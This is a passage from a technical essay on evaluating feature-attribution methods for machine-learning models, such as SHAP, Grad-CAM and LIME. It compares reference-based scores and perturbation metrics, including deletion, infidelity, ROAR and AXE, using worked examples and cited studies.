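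Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome but helps a prediction by removing noise from another feature. Say the average reading is 72 kg, including 2 kg of clothes, and one patient's reading is 83 kg, including 3 kg of clothes. The model predicts a body weight of 80 kg, 10 kg above the average of 70 kg. Multiplying each model weight by its feature's distance from average gives +11 for the reading and −1 for the clothes.

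The model uses the clothes, and its prediction would be 1 kg higher if we replaced this patient's clothes with average ones. The attribution of −1 is therefore correct for the model, but it would count as an error against a reference that lists the features related to the outcome. The clothes would have a value of 0 in that reference, which is correct for the data because they are unrelated to the outcome.

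The example is harmless because everyone understands scales. But in a brain scan or a blood test, a feature that only cancels background noise can get a large attribution, and a scientist may mistake it for a sign of the disease. That would be a misreading, because a faithful attribution doesn't show which features are related to the outcome. If the scientist wants to know that, a reference based on the data is appropriate, and the bad scores most attribution methods get against it will be justified.

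### The weights of a transparent model

One way to avoid the blame problem is to test the explanation method on a model simple enough to read directly. In a linear regression, researchers can see how the prediction depends on each feature, and they can do the same in a logistic regression if they work with the log-odds. Akhavan Rahnama reviews five kinds of evaluation and concludes that only this one avoids the blame problem, because the reference values come from the same model that the method has to explain.

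However, even a linear model has several sets of numbers that could serve as the reference. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+x_2$$

at the input (1, 3), in a population where the features average 0 and 3. The prediction is 5 and the average prediction is 3.

The weights, (2, 1), measure how much the output rises for each unit of a feature, and by this measure the second feature is less important than the first. Weight times value gives (2, 3), which divides up the whole prediction of 5 and makes the second feature more important. Weight times distance from the mean gives (2, 0), which divides up the difference of 2 between this prediction and the average one and makes the second feature irrelevant.

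Each of these vectors is also the output of an attribution method. The gradient gives the weights, Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, and Shapley values with the average case as baseline give the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. The table shows each method's score against each reference.

| Attribution | MAE against weights | MAE against weight × value | MAE against weight × distance from mean |
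|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient×Input (2, 3) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values (2, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each method scores perfectly against its own reference. An analyst who chose either of the first two references would conclude that the plain gradient is better than exact Shapley values, although both attributions are computed without error and the model has only two terms.

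In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) found the same pattern in a trained network. They generated 2,000 cases in which the outcome was x₁ + x₂ + x₃² + x₄ plus noise, with x₂ averaging 2, and explained the network's predictions for 1,000 new cases. The gradient gave x₂ a value close to 1 in nearly every case. Gradient×Input gave it values spread around 2, and Integrated Gradients, with the average case as baseline, gave values spread around 0. Koenen and Wright argue that much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from such differences in what the methods measure, and that gradients are an unsuitable reference for methods that divide up an output.

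Some evaluations nevertheless use a model's weights as the reference for every case. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that a local explanation should depend on the case it explains. If the reference never changes, a method must return the same explanation for every case to get the best possible score. In the loan example, an applicant with large debts and an applicant with none would have the same reference value for debt.

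I would narrow the objection to which question the weights answer. A linear model's slope is the same everywhere, so its weights correctly show how the output responds to a small change in each feature, for every applicant. They are the wrong reference for scoring a method such as SHAP, which reports each feature's contribution to one prediction.

Rawal and colleagues add that the scores commonly used with such a reference can be the same for very different models. Suppose an explanation gives two features positive values and the first value is larger. Scores based only on order, sign or the top features will be the same whether the model's weights are (0.99, 0.01), where the second feature hardly matters, or (0.99, 0.98), where it matters almost as much as the first. This complaint is fair, but it applies to scores that discard the sizes of the values. MAE uses the sizes, and for the explanation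 (0.7, 0.3) it is 0.29 against the first model's weights and 0.485 against the second's.

Akhavan Rahnama also rejects constant weights and prefers weight times value, because it differs from case to case. But that reference has a weakness too, since it depends on where a scale has its zero. If a model of electricity demand adds w units for every degree Celsius, temperature contributes 20w on a 20 °C day. If we convert the temperatures to Fahrenheit, the weight becomes w/1.8 and the value becomes 68, so the contribution is about 37.8w. The model still makes the same predictions, because its constant term absorbs the difference. Multiplying the weight by the distance from the mean avoids this problem, because a day that is 5 °C above average is 9 °F above average, and both give 5w.

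Weight times value makes sense where zero means something is absent, such as the number of missed payments or the count of a word in a text. For temperatures, dates or test scores, the result depends partly on where the scale happens to put zero. Distance from the mean depends on the population, so the same feature can matter a lot when an applicant is compared with the whole country and not at all when they are compared with their neighbours.

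A mismatch with a transparent model's reference value can prove that a method fails to compute what it is supposed to compute, provided the reference value is that quantity. This is about as strong as evidence in this field gets, but it may not extend to the complicated models on which people use attribution methods. Akhavan Rahnama concedes that a method which explains a logistic regression accurately may still explain a neural network badly. Linear models also leave out the case where the methods disagreed earlier, because they have no interaction terms such as 2x₁x₂. The hand-set networks of Matuszek and colleagues are a step towards harder cases with known answers, since their makers know what each network detects, but a network that someone can design by hand is still far simpler than most trained ones.

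### What people mark as important

For images and text, researchers often ask people which parts of the input matter. Radiologists outline the diseased area on an X-ray, or annotators label each word of a film review as positive or negative. The score is then the overlap between these marks and the attribution.

The marks describe how people solve the task, and a model may solve it differently. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, demonstrate this with a reading test in which a model sees a document, a question and several possible answers. Their model chose the right answer 65.7 per cent of the time. When they deleted the questions, it kept its original answer in 64.0 per cent of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

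No human annotator would mark the question as unimportant. For many of these predictions, though, a faithful attribution would give it very little, and a score based on human marks would penalise the attribution for that. (The model clearly did use the question in some cases, since more than a third of its answers changed.)

In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) kept the explanation method fixed and changed the model. They trained a network to recognise diseases on chest X-rays and explained it with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions supporting a diagnosis. Then they trained the network further in two ways, with a penalty that pushed the heat map either into or out of the area that radiologists had outlined.

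The table shows results for two conditions, a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) and an enlarged central part of the chest (enlarged cardiomediastinum). The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's hottest point lies inside the radiologists' outline. AUC measures how well the network separates images with the condition from those without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Network | Collapsed lung: AUC | Collapsed lung: hit rate | Enlarged centre: AUC | Enlarged centre: hit rate |
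|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Pushed into the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Pushed out of the outline | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

A benchmark that ranked explanation methods by hit rate would have rated Grad-CAM nearly useless on one network and excellent on another, although the networks were about equally good at diagnosis. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such a test measures the model and method together, but mainly the model.

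However, I don't think the experiment shows which of the two changed. The extra training may have taught the network to use different parts of the X-ray. Or it may have left the network's reasoning mostly unchanged and altered only what Grad-CAM displays, since the penalty acted directly on the heat map. The hit rate would look the same either way, so the blame problem applies here too.

A match between an attribution and human marks weakly suggests that the model uses sensible evidence and that the method has detected this. Ju and colleagues point out that most attribution methods never see the annotations, so any resemblance probably comes from the model. But a method can also match human marks for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, a method that highlighted whatever object stood out in a photograph would often do well without running the model at all. A mismatch proves only that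 something in the chain differs from human expectation.

Rawal and colleagues make a related objection to any reference that stays the same for a given input, whichever model is being explained. One model can classify a photograph by the animal in it, and another by the snow behind the animal. The correct explanations for the two models differ, so a single outline of the animal can match at most one of them.

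### Exact Shapley values

Exact Shapley values look like the best candidate for reference values, because they are computed from the model, apply to any kind of model and vary from case to case. But they depend on the value function, and the marginal and conditional versions can differ greatly even for the simplest model.

Let the model be f = x₁, which ignores x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is rent. Both are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The applicant is at (1, 1), one standard deviation above average on both.

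The marginal version averages over everyone, so the average income is still 0 when only the rent is known, and v({2}) = 0. The other values are v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 1. Income adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and rent adds nothing, so the attribution is (1, 0).

The conditional version averages only over people with the applicant's rent, whose average income is 0.8, so now v({2}) = 0.8. Income adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, and rent adds 0.8 or 0:

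$$\phi_1=\frac{1+0.2}{2}=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\frac{0.8+0}{2}=0.4.$$

Both attributions are exact, and the MAE between them is 0.4. An explanation of all zeros would have an MAE of 0.5 against either. So a method could compute one kind of Shapley value without error and score hardly better than all zeros when measured against the other kind.

The ranking of the features can change as well. For an applicant at (0.5, 1), the marginal values are (0.5, 0) and the conditional values are (0.1, 0.4), so the conditional values rank rent, which the model never uses, above income, the only feature it does use. This follows from the definition of conditional values, which average the effect of learning income before rent and after it. If we learn income first, it raises the expected prediction by 0.5. If we learn rent first, we expect an income of 0.8, so learning that income is only 0.5 lowers the expected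 prediction by 0.3. The average of these two effects is 0.1.

Marginal values describe what the model does with its inputs, so they always give zero to an unused feature, as in this example. Conditional values describe both what the model does and how features are related in a particular population. If the same applicant applied with the same model in a city where the correlation was 0.2, the conditional values at (1, 1) would be (0.9, 0.1). A developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses needs marginal values, while someone who wants to know what they can learn about the likely decision from an applicant's rent needs conditional values.

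Conditional values don't solve the problem of suppressors. If body weight and clothing weight are normally distributed with standard deviations of 10 kg and 1 kg, the patient's clothes get a conditional value of about −0.45 instead of −1. This value is still not zero, although the clothes are unrelated to the outcome.

An estimator that assumes independent features fills in missing ones without regard to the known ones, so more computation brings it closer to the marginal values. If researchers score it against conditional values, part of its error will remain however much computation it uses. The earlier finding that modelling dependence makes Shapley values more precise is therefore correct, but relevant only to people who want conditional values.

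When the estimator and the reference share a value function, as in the experiments by Kolpaczki and colleagues, a mismatch means the approximation is inaccurate. Exact Shapley values are a good reference for testing software that estimates Shapley values, but comparing estimates with them cannot show whether Shapley values are good explanations.

### A feature that makes no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva, whose comparison of SHAP with exact values came up earlier, answer that separate question with a firm no. Their simplest argument, in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), uses a function of four yes/no features, which we can picture as an alarm. The first feature is a maintenance switch and the other three are sensors. The alarm sounds (output 1) only if the switch is off and exactly one sensor has been triggered. Currently, the switch is off and no sensor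 has been triggered, so the alarm is silent.

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. A set is minimal if dropping any feature from it breaks the guarantee. Here the only minimal set is the three sensors. If none of them has been triggered, the alarm stays silent whether the switch is on or off. So the sensors are relevant and the switch is irrelevant.

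Marques-Silva and Huang compute the Shapley values by averaging the output over all combinations of the unknown features, treating each combination as equally likely. The switch gets the largest value, 11/64 (about 0.172), even though it makes no difference. Each sensor gets −23/192 (about −0.120). The values add up to −3/16, which is the output of 0 minus the average output of 3/16.

Three of the sixteen possible combinations sound the alarm, and the switch is off in all three. Learning that the switch is off therefore doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8. The average also doubles when one or two of the sensors are already known. The switch adds nothing only when all three sensors are known. The Shapley value of 0.172 is an average over all these states of partial knowledge, whereas relevance is defined by what suffices for the actual prediction.

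Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features on all sixteen inputs. In 61.72 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.90 per cent, an irrelevant feature had the single largest value for at least one input, as in the alarm. As shares of all inputs across all the functions, these figures fall to at most about 10 per cent and 0.2 per cent. Most of the functions are also arbitrary lists of zeros and ones that no one would expect a trained model to resemble, so we can learn little from these figures about how often the problem arises in practice.

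They conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. I think the example shows something narrower. It refutes a claim they quote from Strumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. It doesn't violate Shapley's own, weaker condition, that a player who never adds anything to any group gets zero, because the switch adds something to most groups. Someone designing alarms might well want to know that the switch has such a large effect in general, but its Shapley value would mislead someone asking why the alarm is silent now.

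The ranking also depends on the assumption that all combinations are equally likely. If the switch is on only one time in ten and everything else stays the same, its Shapley value falls to about 0.034 and each sensor's becomes about −0.124. The switch then has the smallest value in magnitude, as it should on the relevance view, but that value still isn't zero.

One repair keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the value function. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. For the alarm, only sets that include all three sensors have a value of 1, so the switch gets 0 and each sensor gets 1/3. This shows that the fault, if it is one, lies in the averaging in the original value function, not in Shapley's formula. That fits Marques-Silva and Huang's diagnosis that Shapley values are computed from some sets of features that should be left out.

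The repair has drawbacks too. It gives a set of features that fixes the prediction in 999 out of 1,000 situations no more credit than a set that does nothing. It also takes a lot of computation, since checking for a guarantee means ruling out every exception. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different measure, which uses all the minimal sets of features that fix the prediction and gives a feature a non-zero score exactly when it appears in one of them. They acknowledge that this would be hard to compute for complex models. They also argue that any version of Shapley values that respects relevance is unlikely to have a fast algorithm, even for the restricted class of logical circuits on which exact Shapley values are feasible today.

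The dispute affects scoring. Someone could explain the silent alarm by changing one feature at a time. Changing the switch does nothing, and triggering any one sensor raises the output from 0 to 1, so the attribution is (0, −1, −1, −1). This accurately describes what would set off the alarm, but its MAE against the exact Shapley values is about 0.70, compared with about 0.13 for a blank explanation.

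### Correct values that leave the question open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an analyst who has chosen a value function and computed the Shapley values exactly may still learn nothing from them about how the model behaves.

Their result covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness and are linear, meaning that the attribution of a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. The class of possible models must also be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under these conditions, the attribution can be no better than random guessing for common purposes such as describing how the model behaves near an input, finding out whether it relies on a spurious feature, and advising someone on what to change to get a different decision.

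A small example of my own shows how this can happen. With the baseline at 0 and the input at 1, the model f(x) = x has an attribution of 1. Now add the function

$$h(x)=2x(1-x),$$

which is 0 at both the baseline and the input and forms a hump in between. By completeness, h has an attribution of 0. By linearity, the combined model f + h still has an attribution of 1. But at the input the slope of f is +1 and the slope of h is −2, so the slope of the combined model is −1. A small increase in x raises the output of one model and lowers the output of the other, and their attributions are identical.

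The same hump works in a model with many features. The hump depends on only one feature, so adding it leaves every Shapley value and every Integrated Gradients value unchanged. A tall enough hump can produce any slope. The class of models therefore has to be rich enough to include such humps. If the analyst knows that the model is linear, it can't contain a hump, and the analyst can work out the slope from the attribution.

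If income contributed +5 points to an applicant's predicted risk, that figure compares the applicant's income with the baseline income. It doesn't measure how the prediction would change if the applicant earned slightly more or less. The attribution alone therefore doesn't support the natural assumption that a slightly higher income would raise the predicted risk or that a slightly lower one would reduce it.

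The theorem shows that attributions can fail in this way, but it gives no estimate of how often they do. Many trained models are fairly smooth, and where a feature's effect always goes in the same direction, the sign of its attribution will usually match the sign of the slope. But the analyst can't tell from the attribution whether the model behaves this way. A low MAE against exact values doesn't help, because in the example the error is zero for both models.

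Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it directly. They find that once the task is specific, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. Each of the two models above needs only one extra evaluation. At x = 1.01, the output of f rises from 1 to 1.01, while the output of f + h falls from 1 to 0.9898.

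## Can an attribution be scored without a reference?

In the last example, running each model one more time showed a difference between the models that was not visible in their attributions, without requiring a reference value. Perturbation metrics use this idea to score attributions.

### Removing features in order

Suppose a network is 90 per cent sure that a photograph shows a goldfish, and an attribution gives every pixel a number. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score such an attribution by deletion:

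1. Rank the pixels from the largest attribution to the smallest.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a constant value, a few at a time, and run the network after each step.
3. Plot the probability of "goldfish" against the fraction of pixels removed.
4. Compute the area under this curve.

A small area is good, because it means the probability dropped sharply as soon as the top pixels were removed. Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

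We can try deletion and insertion on the earlier function x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), removing features by setting them to zero. For deletion, the outputs are 3, 0 and 0 if x₁ is removed first, and 3, 1 and 0 if x₂ is. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.75 and 1.25. For insertion, the outputs are 0, 1 and 3 if x₁ comes first (area 1.25), and 0, 0 and 3 if x₂ does (area 0.75). Ranking x₁ first therefore scores better on both. Both metrics test only the order of the features, so the attributions (2, 1), (3, 2) and (100, 1), which all rank x₁ first, get the same scores.

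For text, the usual scores are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that give reasons for their outputs. The explanation here is a rationale, a set R of words that supposedly led to the prediction. Let s be the probability of the predicted class, x∖R the text without those words, and x_R those words alone. Then

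$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R).$$

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence when the rationale is removed, and low sufficiency, meaning the model is almost as confident with the rationale alone as with the full input.

The same rationale can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) uses the example review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Suppose a model assigns a 95 per cent probability that the review is positive, which falls to 93 per cent without "great" and to 90 per cent with only "great". The rationale "great" then has a sufficiency of 0.05, which is good, and a comprehensiveness of 0.02, which is very poor. Comparisons are also fair only between rationales of similar length, because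 a rationale that includes the entire review always has a sufficiency of 0.

An attribution ranks all the words, so Zhou and Shah average over every cut-off. If x̃⁽ˡ⁾ is the text without its l top-ranked words, and L is the number of words, comprehensiveness becomes

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x)-f(\tilde x^{(l)})\bigr].$$

Averaged comprehensiveness is the original output minus the average height of the deletion curve, so it is almost the same score as deletion with the direction reversed. Averaged sufficiency corresponds to insertion in the same way. A good result on both deletion and comprehensiveness is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

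Redundant features are a problem for all scores of this kind. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs 1 if at least one of two inputs is active. When both are active, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so whichever input is removed first looks unimportant.

### Adding noise

For tabular data, *OpenXAI* (2022), a widely used benchmark, includes a pair of scores based on the prediction gap, the absolute change in the model's output after an alteration. PGI is the average gap when the alteration affects the k most important features, according to the explanation. PGU is the average gap when it affects the unimportant ones. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) writes them in essentially this form:

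$$\text{PGI}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x)-f(x'_{\text{top-}k})\bigr|,\qquad \text{PGU}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x)-f(x'_{\text{rest}})\bigr|.$$

The subscript shows which features change. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) describes a version that adds independent, normally distributed noise to each chosen feature. A good attribution has a high PGI and a low PGU. The attribution only determines which features receive noise, so reversing all of its signs changes neither score.

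The amount of noise can decide the result. Rawal and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and ignores x₂. They explain its output at (2, 2). An explanation that names x₂ gets a PGI of 0, as it should, while one that names x₁ gets a PGI equal to the probability that the noise pushes x₁ below zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, that probability is about 3 in 100,000, so the right and wrong explanations are practically tied. With a standard deviation of 2, the right explanation's PGI rises to 0.16. But the data in this example lie in clusters centred two units from the boundary, and noise that large often produces points where there are hardly any data. Rawal and colleagues add that an analyst could tune the noise properly only by knowing in advance which explanation should score higher.

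### Infidelity

None of these scores uses the sizes of the attributions. Infidelity does. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. If I is the vector of amounts by which a test lowers each feature, an attribution φ implies that the output will fall by I·φ. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast over the tests:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I\cdot\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

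A lower error is better. For x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with features removed by setting them to zero, the attribution (2, 1) is off by 1 from the change in output when either feature is removed alone, and exact when both are removed. The attribution (3, 2) is exact for each single removal and off by 2 when both are removed.

| Tests, equally weighted | Infidelity of (2, 1) | Infidelity of (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
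| Remove x₁; remove x₂; remove both | (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 | (0 + 0 + 4)/3 = 1.33 |
| Remove x₁; remove x₂ | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 4 |

So the choice of perturbations determines which attribution scores better. More generally, suppose a share w of the tests remove both features and the rest are split equally between the two single removals. Then (2, 1) scores 1 − w and (3, 2) scores 4w, so their ranking reverses at w = 0.2.

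With all three tests weighted equally, the attribution (2.33, 1.33) has the lowest possible score, 0.44, so neither of the two attributions being compared is the best possible. LIME returned the same attribution earlier under one of its weightings.

Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient if the tests change one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount, and occlusion if they remove one feature at a time. Tests that remove groups of features, with a particular weight on each test, lead to Shapley values. The test that removes every feature has infinite weight, so the attributions must add up to the full change of 3. Of the pairs that sum to 3, (2, 1) has the smallest squared error on the two tests that remove a single feature.

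If the tests only remove one input at a time, a blank explanation can get the best score. Suppose a function outputs 1 if either of its two inputs is active, and both are active. Removing one input doesn't change the output, so the blank explanation (0, 0) has an infidelity of 0. When the tests also include removing both inputs, its infidelity rises to 0.33, and (0.5, 0.5) has a lower infidelity of 0.17.

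The formula multiplies each attribution by the change in the feature, so it requires an effect per unit, whereas SHAP and occlusion give whole contributions. The two are equal at (1, 1), but at (2, 1) the contributions from single-feature removal are (6, 4). Entering these directly gives a predicted fall of 2 × 6 = 12 when x₁ goes to zero, but the true fall is 6. The analyst must first divide each contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of explanation separately.

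Infidelity is arbitrary only when nobody can say why the tests were chosen. Yeh and colleagues define the tests as the perturbations of interest, and sometimes an analyst knows which ones those are. If a lender wants to know what would happen if one item on an application changed, single changes are the right tests and (3, 2) rightly scores best.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing features often creates off-manifold inputs, which are unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's score for "goldfish" may fall because the removed pixels were evidence of a goldfish, or because the model responds strangely to the grey patches that replaced them. This problem affects some attributions more than others, because removing scattered pixels changes an image differently from removing a single area.

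Petsiuk and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which an alteration creates false evidence. If an analyst restores an oval region on a plain background, the classifier may label it a balloon, so they use a blurred background for insertion. For deletion, however, they found that blurring small regions doesn't work, because a good classifier can fill in the missing details from the surroundings. A natural-looking replacement can therefore leave the evidence in place. Yeh and colleagues similarly note that removing random sets of pixels loses very little information, and propose removing whole squares instead.

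*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a more thorough answer, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the features with the highest attribution ranks from every case in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. It repeats this for larger fractions of the features, with five training runs at each fraction to average out chance. If accuracy falls sharply, the attributions found important features. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain the fall, because the new model trained on inputs with the same gaps.

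But the new model is different from the one being explained. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only x₁, although a second feature, x₂, would allow the same accuracy. A correct attribution gives the credit to x₁. When the researcher removes x₁ and retrains, the new model learns to use x₂ and accuracy stays the same, so ROAR counts the correct attribution as a failure. The 2018 paper itself notes that when several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR mainly indicates how well a method identifies key features of the dataset, and Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for faithfulness scores because it changes the model.

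Retraining can also let the model learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If an attribution marks exactly the pixels that make up each dog, removing them leaves dog-shaped holes, and the retrained network could learn to recognise dogs by those holes.

So ROAR is a reasonable test for someone who wants to know which features carry information about the outcome, such as a biologist looking for useful measurements. An auditor of a particular credit model needs to test that model rather than a retrained one. Training a model on inputs with random gaps makes later removals familiar to it, but this doesn't help with a model already in use. The objection that removals are unfamiliar matters little if applicants can leave a field blank, because the model's response to a blank field is then part of the behaviour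 the auditor wants to understand.

### Scores that share an explainer's assumptions

The results of Yeh and colleagues also mean that a perturbation metric can favour an attribution method because both use the same calculation. Zhou and Shah give two examples of such metrics. One measures whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. The other is the rank correlation between the attributions and the falls in output when each word is removed alone. Occlusion defines a word's attribution as that fall, so no other method can beat it on either metric.

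The overlap is often looser than this. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) introduces a method that masks parts of an image and records the output to build its maps. The method had the best insertion score of those compared, which the paper says was expected because the method perturbs the input much as the metric does.

Rawal and colleagues extend this criticism to PGI. They argue that many scores measure how well an attribution, used as a linear approximation, matches the model on random points near the input. LIME fits such an approximation, so it will do well on these scores by construction. Rawal and colleagues regard PGI as the same kind of score, except that it uses absolute errors instead of squared ones.

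That argument works for infidelity but not for PGI as defined above, because PGI never compares the attributions' values with the model's response. For f = x₁ + x₂² at (0, 0), with noise of standard deviation 2, a linear fit gives x₁ a slope of 1 and x₂ a slope of 0, because x₂² rises equally on both sides of 0. LIME with this noise therefore ranks x₁ first. But noise in x₂ changes the output by 4 on average and noise in x₁ by only 1.6, so PGI is higher for an explanation that ranks x₂ first. PGI and LIME may well fail in the same situations because both rely on noise around the input, but LIME is not guaranteed to get the highest PGI.

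An assumption shared by a score and a method is harmless if it matches the user's question. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing each word alone should use occlusion, and a score that ranks occlusion first is working properly. But that high ranking shouldn't be presented as independent evidence that occlusion is a good method, because the scoring rests on the same assumption.

### Building an explainer to win

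If a score measures quality, we could skip the usual methods and search for the attribution with the best score. Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable if such a search is possible, and they ran one for averaged comprehensiveness minus averaged sufficiency.

This score depends only on how the words are ranked. A typical sentence in their film-review dataset has 19 words, which can be ranked in more than 10¹⁷ ways, so they can't try them all. But the score is a sum with one term for each step of the ranking, so they can build the ranking word by word using beam search. At each step they extend the partial rankings they have kept with every remaining word, then keep the 100 best results. The table shows the average scores.

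| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it, so the search might find rankings that exploit quirks of the model instead of describing it. Zhou and Shah looked for this and report no strong evidence of it. Their explanations also did well on average on other metrics and were competitive in tests with known answers, so they recommend using the search in practice.

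The success on other metrics is weaker support than it seems, because the metrics in their study all assume that changing an important feature should change the prediction a lot. The tests with known answers are better evidence, though these results come from a case study of one model on short reviews. Still, anyone who objects to the searched explanations has to identify a flaw that the score failed to measure.

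Zhou and Shah also point out that, conversely, we can invent a metric that ranks any explainer first, however bad it is, such as closeness to its own output. They conclude that researchers should judge explanations by their demonstrable usefulness in real tasks. Readers should also ask where a score came from. For example, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, discuss a paper that introduced both a score and GreedyAS, a method that optimises it, so we would expect GreedyAS to win on that score.

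The model's owner can also raise the scores without improving the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) did this with a procedure that detects whether the model has received a full text or one with words removed. On a dataset of medical articles, the comprehensiveness of random attributions rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's accuracy score stayed at 58.2. LIME scored only 0.16 without the procedure. A high comprehensiveness score from a developer who controls the model is therefore poor evidence that the explanations are good, unless someone else can inspect how the model handles texts with words removed.

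### Nearest neighbours instead of altered inputs

Rawal and colleagues propose a score that avoids both references and altered inputs. It is called AXE, and it measures whether the features that an explanation calls important are enough to predict the model's output from other real cases. For each case i:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions in absolute value.
2. Ignore all other features in the dataset.
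3. Find the k cases closest to case i on the features that remain.
4. Predict the model's output for case i from the model's outputs for these neighbours.

AXE is the share of cases in which this prediction ŷᵢ equals the model's actual output m(xᵢ):

$$\text{AXE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y_i=m(x_i)\bigr].$$

The score doesn't use the neighbours' true outcomes, because the aim is to explain the model. To avoid choosing n, an analyst can compute the score for every n and take the area under the resulting curve. The published algorithm doesn't specify whether case i may count as its own neighbour. Case i must be excluded, because otherwise with k = 1 its nearest neighbour would be itself, and nearly every explanation would get a perfect score.

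In the earlier example, where the model outputs 1 if x₁ is positive, the data form four equal clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). Near (2, 2), neighbours chosen by x₁ nearly all have an output of 1, so the prediction is right. Neighbours chosen by x₂ come equally from both sides of the boundary, so the prediction is right only about half the time. AXE is therefore close to 1 for the right explanation and close to 0.5 for the wrong one. This holds for a wide range of k, and there is no noise to tune. Rawal and colleagues also found AXE better than PGI and PGU at detecting deliberately misleading explanations.

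In this example, however, the ignored feature carries no information about the model's output. Real features are often correlated, and then a feature the model ignores can score very well. Suppose the model is the same, but x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0 and a correlation of 0.98, as in the earlier near-duplicate example. Neighbours chosen by x₂ now have similar values of x₁ too, and for most of them x₁ will usually have the same sign as the x₂ used to choose them. The two features have the same sign in about 94 per cent of cases, so with plenty of data an explanation that contains only the ignored feature gets an AXE of about 0.94.

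A feature that the model ignores can even score higher than the features it uses. Suppose a fraud model flags an order if the card's country differs from the delivery country. There are two countries, and all four combinations are equally common. The dataset also has a column for whether the two countries differ, but the model doesn't use it. With n = 1, an explanation whose top feature is the unused column gets an AXE of 1, because all orders with the same value in that column get the same output. An explanation whose top feature is either country gets about 0.5, because half of the orders with any given card country or delivery country are flagged.

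Changing only the unused column would show that the model ignores it, because the output would stay the same. But the changed order would have two different countries and not cross a border, which is the kind of impossible input AXE is meant to avoid. A second model that read only the border column would flag the same real orders as the first. If a score avoids off-manifold inputs and is based only on the models' outputs, it therefore can't tell the two models apart.

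The non-sensitivity score in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) counts the features whose attribution is zero although they affect the output, or non-zero although they don't. In the fraud example, an attribution that credits only the border column is wrong about all three features, so it scores 3, while one that credits only the two countries scores 0.

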